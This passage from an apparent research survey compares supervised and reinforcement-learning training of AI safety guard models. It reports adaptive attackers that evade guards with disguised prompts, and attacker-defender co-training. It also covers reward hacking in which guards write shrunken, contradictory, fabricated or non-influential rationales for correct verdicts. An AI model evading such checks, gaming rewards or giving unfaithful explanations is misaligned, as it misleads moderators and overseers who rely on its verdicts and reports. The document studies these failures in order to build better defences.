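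ARBITER's mistakes also suggest that the datasets define harm differently. The version trained on WildGuardMix flagged 38% of the harmless prompts in AEGIS 2.0, compared with 13% for the version trained on AEGIS 2.0 itself. The version trained on ToxicChat missed 36% of the harmful prompts in WildGuardMix. A guard that perfectly applied the definition it was trained on would still make mistakes like these. No training method can teach a model a definition that appears in neither its training data nor its prompt, which may be why RSafe did better when given the test's own policy.

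The evidence from guard models is mixed on whether GRPO's lead over SFT grows on unfamiliar data, as it should if SFT mainly memorises. In Yaldiz and colleagues' comparison, GRPO's average lead was slightly smaller on the unfamiliar XSTest (1.6 points) than on prompts like those in training (2.1). With RePolicy, GRPO improved results on most new test sets but worsened them on OpenAgentSafety. In medicine, *ChestPheNoT* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that adding GRPO to its largest fine-tuned model for reading chest radiology reports left F1 unchanged on familiar reports and raised it by 2.3 points on reports from another institution, though each figure comes from a single training run.

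### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test tries each disguised prompt once, but a real attacker can keep trying. If a guard catches 94% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Raising the catch rate to 96% only lowers that chance to 87%, so a gain of a point or two on a fixed benchmark offers little protection against a persistent attacker, especially one who learns from each failure.

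Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, report that an automated attacker that adapts to feedback evaded YuFeng-XGuard almost every time, although the guard had scored 97.6 on fixed attack prompts. Its developers had acknowledged that it might remain vulnerable to new or adaptive attacks. The result shows how much a fixed test can overstate a guard's robustness, but it doesn't show that SFT is to blame, because the researchers did not attack a version of the guard trained with GRPO.

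One defence is to keep training the guard on attacks aimed at its current weaknesses. Qi and colleagues start with Qwen3Guard and have an attacker disguise each training prompt until the guard gives the wrong verdict or the attempts run out. They then use an ordinary supervised loss to train the guard on the correct labels for both the original and disguised prompts. The attacker also disguises harmless prompts, so an elaborate disguise alone doesn't indicate harm. The resulting guard caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine benchmarks and let through nearly all ordinary harmless ones.

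SFT suits training on adversarial prompts because the most useful examples are the ones the guard gets wrong. GRPO would get little training signal from a disguised prompt that fools the guard in almost every rollout.

*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) also uses SFT, for a guard that checks whether an AI agent's actions comply with a policy. In each round, the system generates requests from an archive of attack strategies, labels the results, and fine-tunes the guard on equal numbers of violations and compliant cases. It also includes examples from earlier rounds, which should help the guard keep detecting old attacks. New strategies join the archive once they pass a check.

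Guards improve when trained against an attacker, but the attacker can keep finding weaknesses. *FORK* (2026) describes a guard and an attacker that take turns updating. Averaged over all versions of the attacker, the share of attacks that succeeded within five attempts fell from 51.0% to 36.5% after the guard's first update and to 32.7% after its second. The attacker's next update then raised its success rate against the twice-updated guard from 31.2% to 35.9%. The researchers measured these rates on the 65 cases used for training, so the guard might do worse on new ones.

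*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a defence model trained alongside an evolving attacker. Used as a guard without further training, the model stopped every attack from a method not used in its training. An attacker who could adapt to the finished guard would be a harder test.

The clearest examples of reinforcement learning against a learning attacker involve agents and chatbots, not safety judgment models. In *AdvEvo-MARL* (2025), groups of agents learned to resist attackers that were also learning. Compared with training against a fixed attacker, this lowered the success of one type of attack by 12%, and of two others only marginally. *CoER* (2026) describes an agent trained in a similar way to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, with SFT as the final stage. Neither paper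 compares SFT and reinforcement learning for safety judgment models.

Such training may not protect a model against a different attacker. Qi and colleagues also attacked the released models from MAGIC, an earlier project that used reinforcement learning to train a chatbot and its attacker in turn. More than 92% of their attacks succeeded.

A limited literature search found no safety judgment model clearly trained by reinforcement learning against an attacker that also learns, and no adaptive attack on both SFT and reinforcement-learning versions of the same guard. Alibaba's SFT and GRPO models would suit such a test. The attacker would get the same number of attempts against each model and would need to adapt to each separately, because attacks tuned to the SFT model could make the GRPO model look more robust than it is.

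## Whether the explanations can be trusted

A moderator who removes the amoxicillin post may have to tell its author why. If the guard wrote a rationale, the moderator will probably start from it and may also use it to check the guard's verdict. So a misleading rationale can do harm even when the verdict is correct.

A trustworthy rationale needs three properties, and any of them can fail on the amoxicillin post:

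| Property | What it requires | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The rationale is true to the content and the policy | The model writes that the poster wants money for the amoxicillin and answers "unsafe". The verdict is right, but the post offers the drug free. |
| Consistency | The verdict follows from the rationale | The model writes that amoxicillin needs a prescription and that the rule covers gifts, then answers "safe". |
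| Influence | The rationale helped to produce the verdict | The model writes a true and consistent rationale, but it flags every post that names a drug and would have answered "unsafe" whatever it wrote. |

An explanation that has no influence on the model's verdict is the hardest failure to notice, because nothing in the text is wrong. A moderator would discover it only when the same model flagged a harmless question, such as which pharmacy is open on Sundays for someone collecting their amoxicillin.

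Researchers mean different things when they call a rationale "faithful". *RFEval* (2026), a test of general reasoning models, requires both consistency and influence. Liu and colleagues at Meta use "faithfulness" for how well a model follows its instructions, and "factuality" for how well it keeps to the facts in the policy. By their definition, a rationale could be faithful without having affected the verdict.

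### What a reward for correct verdicts does to the rationale

When Meta's reward depended on the verdict, the model's explanations shrank to fewer than 50 words, and some contained almost nothing before the final "true" or "false". Liu and colleagues describe this as reward hacking.

The shrinkage also suggests that much of the original reasoning had little influence on the verdicts. If the longer explanations had led to more correct verdicts, GRPO should have preserved them. This inference is uncertain because some versions of GRPO favour outputs of a particular length regardless of quality. The researchers changed how they normalised the rewards to reduce that bias.

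Factual errors appeared to become less common during training. The team measured them with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge and with a separate model that detects unsupported statements. They concluded that errors fell largely because the explanations got shorter and so contained fewer statements that could be wrong.

If each factual claim has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, an explanation with 20 claims has a 64% chance of containing at least one error, while an explanation with four has a 19% chance. A model that went from 20 claims to four would therefore look much more truthful, although each claim was as unreliable as before. Counting errors per claim avoids this problem.

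The researchers then compared reinforcement learning alone with SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and found a different weakness in each:

- **Reinforcement learning alone.** The model became much worse at following instructions. Its outputs could be unstructured, drift off the topic or break the limits set in the prompt.
- **SFT, then reinforcement learning.** The model kept a clear structure but made more factual errors. It wrote plausible rationales for the correct label that the content or the policy did not support.

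The second result follows from how GRPO works. When a rollout reaches the correct verdict, GRPO reinforces any false claims in it along with the verdict. SFT has already taught the model to write fluent rationales, so the false claims sound convincing.

The first result may depend on the details of the training. RSafe learned its format through reinforcement learning alone, but its training included an explicit reward for the format and a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Meta's training had no such penalty. Its prompts were also more demanding, with several policy steps and a separate answer for each.

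### Contradictions after supervised fine-tuning

SFT doesn't guarantee a trustworthy rationale either. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found in *ConsisGuard* that guards fine-tuned on written rationales sometimes write a rationale concluding that a text is harmful and then label it safe, or conclude that it is harmless and then flag it. An operator who reads only the verdicts would see a missed harm or a false alarm, with no sign that the rationale had reached the right answer.

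A model can contradict reasoning it has just written, possibly because in SFT it always sees a teacher's rationale followed by the correct verdict. It can learn to predict that verdict from the original text as well as from the rationale. When the model later writes a wrong rationale, the text and the rationale support different verdicts, and the model may follow the text.

ARBITER, the guard that weighs a safe and an unsafe reading of each prompt, was trained with SFT alone. Islam and colleagues had two people read its reasoning on 200 prompts, half safe and half unsafe. The final verdict agreed with the conclusion of the reasoning in about 85% of cases. In some of the other 15%, the reasoning may never have reached a conclusion, because ARBITER has only 40 tokens to compare its two readings.

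The reasoning reached the correct answer in about 80% of the 200 cases. Based on its error rates on the full test set, ARBITER's verdicts would be right about 86% of the time on an equal mix of safe and unsafe prompts. If the sample was typical, the verdict was right more often than the reasoning when the two disagreed. The model was apparently using information that wasn't in its reasoning, which helps accuracy but makes the reasoning a less reliable account of the decision.

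Wang, Chu and colleagues tried to remove the contradictions by improving the training data. They took prompts and replies from GuardReasoner's training set, gave DeepSeek-R1 the correct label for each one, and had it write a rationale. A judge model then scored every rationale from 1 to 10 on whether it applied the policy correctly and whether the label followed from it. They discarded rationales with a low combined score and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the rest.

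A further stage works on the model's internal activations. It first identifies the attention heads (components that pass information between words) that matter most for writing the rationale, and those that matter most for choosing the verdict. Training then pushes the activity of both groups towards the pattern seen in highly consistent examples. This is meant to keep the verdict tied to the reasoning inside the model as well as in the text.

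These are the results for the 7B model, with consistency scored out of 10:

| Training | F1, prompts | Consistency, prompts | F1, replies | Consistency, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.94 | 8.02 | 68.05 | 8.42 |
| SFT on filtered rationales | 81.10 | 9.11 | 80.78 | 9.09 |
| The same, with the internal stage | 81.58 | 9.39 | 81.65 | 9.41 |

"Consistency" here combines the judge's scores for whether the explanation is faithful to the policy and whether the verdict follows from the explanation. Filtering reduced both kinds of contradiction compared with ordinary SFT, and the internal stage reduced them further. Filtering for correct use of the policy improved accuracy more than filtering for contradictions. Removing the policy filter lowered F1 on prompts by 1.7 points, compared with 0.7 for removing the contradiction filter.

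The same judge selected the training rationales and evaluated the finished model, using the same criteria both times, so part of the improvement may come from learning what this judge scores highly. The scores also vary between experiments. The untrained 7B model scored 8.02 on prompts in one comparison and 8.39 in another, a larger difference than the internal stage made.

DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs, had the highest consistency, scoring 9.65 on prompts and 9.71 on replies, although its F1 was slightly below ConsisGuard's. Wang, Chu and colleagues argue that DPO improves consistency mainly on the surface, because the internal activity for reasoning and for the verdict stayed less closely connected. Surface consistency is still valuable to a moderator who reads the output. DPO's scores suggest that showing a model bad examples as well as good ones helps it avoid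 contradicting itself.

Contradictions between a rationale and its verdict are easy to find because a second model can compare the two without being given the correct answer. In the ConsisGuard experiments, cases with lower consistency scores also had lower F1. A platform could therefore send every contradictory output to a moderator.

### More accurate verdicts with no better evidence

False statements are harder to catch, because someone has to compare the rationale with the original content. Wang, Zhao and colleagues did this for guards that judge memes in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (2026). They broke each rationale into small visual claims, such as "a man is holding a bottle", and had a vision model check each claim against the image. The grounding score is the share of claims that the image supported.

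They also tested whether the rationale explained the harm correctly. They used only rationales without visual errors and looked for three mistakes: inventing harm in a harmless meme, explaining away real harm, and blaming the wrong thing in a harmful meme. The attribution score is 100 minus the average rate of these mistakes.

One of the guards was Thyme, which can crop and enlarge parts of an image while it reasons. The researchers trained it with SFT and then reinforcement learning. The table compares it with the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which simply reasons before answering:

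| Memes about | Accuracy | Grounding | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 (Harm-C) | 66.4 → 78.9 | 73.3 → 71.4 | 80.7 → 79.9 |
| US politics (Harm-P) | 56.9 → 65.1 | 76.4 → 76.2 | 76.6 → 72.0 |
| Women (MAMI) | 71.4 → 78.3 | 81.4 → 80.7 | 75.9 → 70.7 |
| LGBTQ+ Pride (PrideMM) | 60.2 → 74.6 | 75.7 → 77.5 | 72.7 → 65.3 |

Accuracy rose by an average of 10.5 points, grounding hardly changed, and attribution fell by 4.5 points. About a quarter of the visual claims were still unsupported. Thyme's reward included a term for consistent reasoning as well as correct verdicts, so rewarding consistency was not enough to make the explanations true.

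DeepEyes, a guard trained by reinforcement learning without SFT, showed a similar pattern. It had higher accuracy and lower grounding on all four datasets, whether compared with the 7B or the 32B model. The right baseline is unclear because the paper groups DeepEyes with models of 32 billion parameters, but its appendix describes training it from the 7B model. Ordinary GRPO on the 7B model raised average accuracy by 6.7 points and lowered grounding by 1.3.

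Methods other than reinforcement learning can also produce this result. Most of the other guards in the study changed how a model inspects or discusses an image, without training it on the task. One of them, U-CoT+, turns the meme into a text description and then reasons about the description. On the COVID-19 memes, it raised accuracy from 66.4% to 72.0% but lowered grounding from 73.3% to 63.9%. The study included no version of Thyme trained with SFT alone, so it can't show whether SFT or reinforcement learning is worse for grounding.

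A correct verdict often came with a wrong explanation. When an untrained eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model correctly flagged a Pride meme, it misidentified the meme's stance 45% of the time. A moderator who relied on that explanation could be right to remove the post but misinform its author about why.

### Rewarding the rationale itself

A reward for the verdict leaves the rationale largely unchecked, so developers have tried to reward the rationale directly. Liu and colleagues at Meta used four equally weighted rewards, one of which was a grade for the reasoning based on a written rubric. For a task that compares profiles, one rubric question was whether the reasoning had correctly compared the two profile images.

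| F1 on Task 1 | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and format | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Verdict, format and length | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Verdict, format, length and rubric | 0.61 | 0.60 |

For Qwen3 8B, the rubric produced the whole gain, and making the model write more did nothing by itself. This suggests that better reasoning can lead to better verdicts, although the confidence intervals overlap. F1 measures only the verdicts, and Liu and colleagues don't report measuring factual errors again after adding the rubric, so it is unclear whether the explanations became more truthful.

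Equal weights also give the model as much incentive to earn a good reasoning grade as to reach the correct verdict. If each reward is either 0 or 1, a rollout with a wrong verdict but full marks for format, length and reasoning earns 0.75, the same as one that gets everything right except the reasoning. A good judge should rarely give full marks to reasoning that leads to a wrong verdict, but a weak one might. Capital One's AdaGuard avoids this problem by never letting a good grade make up for a wrong verdict.

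The first reward for GuardAdvisor, the guard that writes warnings for a chatbot, came from a simpler check, a program that looked for matching keywords in the model's output and the reference answer. Within six steps of training, the reward was close to its maximum, but some explanations contradicted their labels. In one example from *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, the output calls a request harmless, then explains that the request seeks places that sell alcohol in the UK without checking ages and that answering would be harmful. The program matched the keywords for "harmless" and gave the reward.

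The judge model that replaced the program handles these contradictions but does much less to ensure that explanations are true. Its instructions include the model's output and the reference answer, but not the user's prompt, and they require the model's explanation to share only one substantial reason with the reference explanation. For example, if the reference explanation says that a post gives away a prescription drug, and the model adds that the drug was stolen from a hospital, the judge could accept the model's explanation even if the post never mentions a theft. The added claim doesn't contradict the reference, and the judge can't check it against the post.

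GuardAdvisor writes its label before its explanation, so the explanation can't influence the label. The model's reward can therefore make the explanation consistent with the label, but can't make it an account of how the model decided.

### Persuasive text and true text

The stolen-drug example points to a general risk with judge models. A judge that can't check a claim has to rely on how plausible it sounds, and specific, confident claims often sound more plausible than vague ones. Reinforcement learning with such a judge would then make convincing fabrications more common.

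The judge's preferences matter most once the model has learned to give correct verdicts. Suppose all eight rollouts correctly call the amoxicillin post unsafe. A reward for the verdict alone gives them equal scores, so they don't change the model. If a judge also scores the rationales, and it rejects two that are plain and accurate but accepts six that add an invented detail, standard GRPO gives each accurate rationale an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others +0.58. The update then comes entirely from the judge's mistake. At Meta, the judge's scores probably also came to determine most of the update, because the verdict score quickly became high while the rubric score kept rising for most of the training.

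Neither Meta nor GuardAdvisor's developers report testing whether their judge prefers persuasive text to true text. A simple test would be to insert one false but plausible detail into each of several accurate rationales and see whether the judge's score falls.

One way to reduce the risk is to give the judge the original content and ask it about one small claim at a time. Wang, Zhao and colleagues built this into a training method called TCG-RL. Its reward covers the format, the verdict and the share of visual claims that the image supports. It also compares that share with the score of a rationale that the untrained model wrote without enlarging any part of the image. The reward includes a bonus if the new rationale scores clearly higher, such as 90% against 75%, and a penalty if it scores clearly lower. Small differences have no effect. The comparison is meant to reward the use of visual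 tools only when they improve the explanation.

These are averages over the four meme datasets, all with the 7B model:

| Training | Accuracy | Grounding | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| GRPO | 70.4 | 75.4 | 74.6 |
| Thyme | 74.2 | 76.5 | 72.0 |
| TCG-RL without the comparison | 72.3 | 86.7 | 79.9 |
| TCG-RL | 74.4 | 96.3 | 81.0 |

TCG-RL matched Thyme's accuracy and cut the share of unsupported claims from about 24% to 4%. This is the strongest evidence in this report that reinforcement learning can produce truthful explanations without reducing accuracy, if the reward checks for truthfulness.

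But the test uses the same procedure as the reward, so the model may have learned to write claims that this particular checker accepts. It could also raise its score by avoiding difficult claims. Colours, numbers of objects and relations between people cause more errors than naming what is in the picture, so a rationale that leaves them out will look more accurate.

One published example suggests that an explanation can contain nothing false and still omit the fact a moderator most needs. A COVID-19 meme shows a man with a bottle of bleach, with captions calling it medicine and claiming that it kills the virus. Thyme misidentified the bleach as cough drops and labelled the meme harmless. TCG-RL read the captions and correctly flagged the meme, but its explanation refers to the bleach only as "a product". Evaluators would therefore need to check explanations for omissions as well as false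 claims, perhaps by asking whether someone who had read only the explanation could tell what was wrong with the post.

### Whether the reasoning influences the verdict

Readers can judge from the text whether an explanation is true and consistent, but testing whether it influenced the model's decision requires an experiment. Islam and colleagues ran one on the phrases that ARBITER quotes as evidence when it classifies a prompt as unsafe. They deleted those phrases from the prompt, ran the model again to see whether its probability of "unsafe" fell, and concluded that the model does rely on them. The test is weaker than it looks, because removing "amoxicillin" from the buy-and-sell post also removes the violation. A good guard model should then give a lower probability of "unsafe" even if its explanation had nothing to do with its first decision.

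Interrupting the reasoning is a more direct test. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, stopped general-purpose models at each point in their reasoning and measured the probability the models then assigned to their eventual answer. A rise from 0.95 before reasoning to 0.97 afterwards means the reasoning had almost no influence, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.97 near the end means it mattered a great deal.

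They also tested whether the reasoning was complete enough for someone else to check. They removed the answer from the text and asked GPT-4o-mini to work it out, once with the original question and once without. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer both times.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. The reasoning's influence on the answer fell for 19 kinds, and its sufficiency fell for 17. By the end of training, the reasoning had almost no influence on the answer for 18 kinds. Both measures rose reliably only on puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well, so the model had probably learned to solve those puzzles without needing its written reasoning.

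This is compatible with the reasoning-swap test by Yaldiz and colleagues, even though the verdicts of their GRPO moderators nearly always followed reasoning borrowed from another prompt. A model may lean strongly towards "unsafe" before it reasons and still answer "safe" if someone inserts text that concludes the post is harmless. The swap shows that the stated conclusion can control the verdict, but not that the model's own reasoning changed its initial leaning.

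Yu and colleagues mostly chose puzzles with more than two possible answers, so their results may not carry over to safety verdicts. Applying a simple policy might take even less reasoning than solving a puzzle, while applying a new rule with several exceptions might take more. They also found that influence and sufficiency tended to rise as the reasoning got longer, which makes the collapse of Meta's explanations look more worrying.

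Two remedies raised both measures in their experiments. One was a small amount of SFT on good reasoning before reinforcement learning, and the measures kept rising during reinforcement learning. The other was adding rewards for influence and sufficiency, which needed no expert reasoning to copy and didn't reduce accuracy. The first result supports using SFT before reinforcement learning, but it doesn't remove the problem Meta found with that order, because reasoning can influence an answer and still contain false claims.

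Search agents, which look up information before they answer, have a similar weakness. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that agents rewarded only for correct answers often reach them through reasoning that doesn't reflect what they found. It proposes also rewarding reasoning that matches the retrieved information and answers that match the reasoning.

A guard developer could measure how much the reasoning influences the verdict, without any new labels, by making the model give its verdict before the reasoning, halfway through and at the end. Where the verdict never changes, the platform could skip the reasoning and save computation. If the platform still wanted to give the moderator an explanation, it would have to present the explanation as a justification of the verdict, not as a record of how the model reached it.
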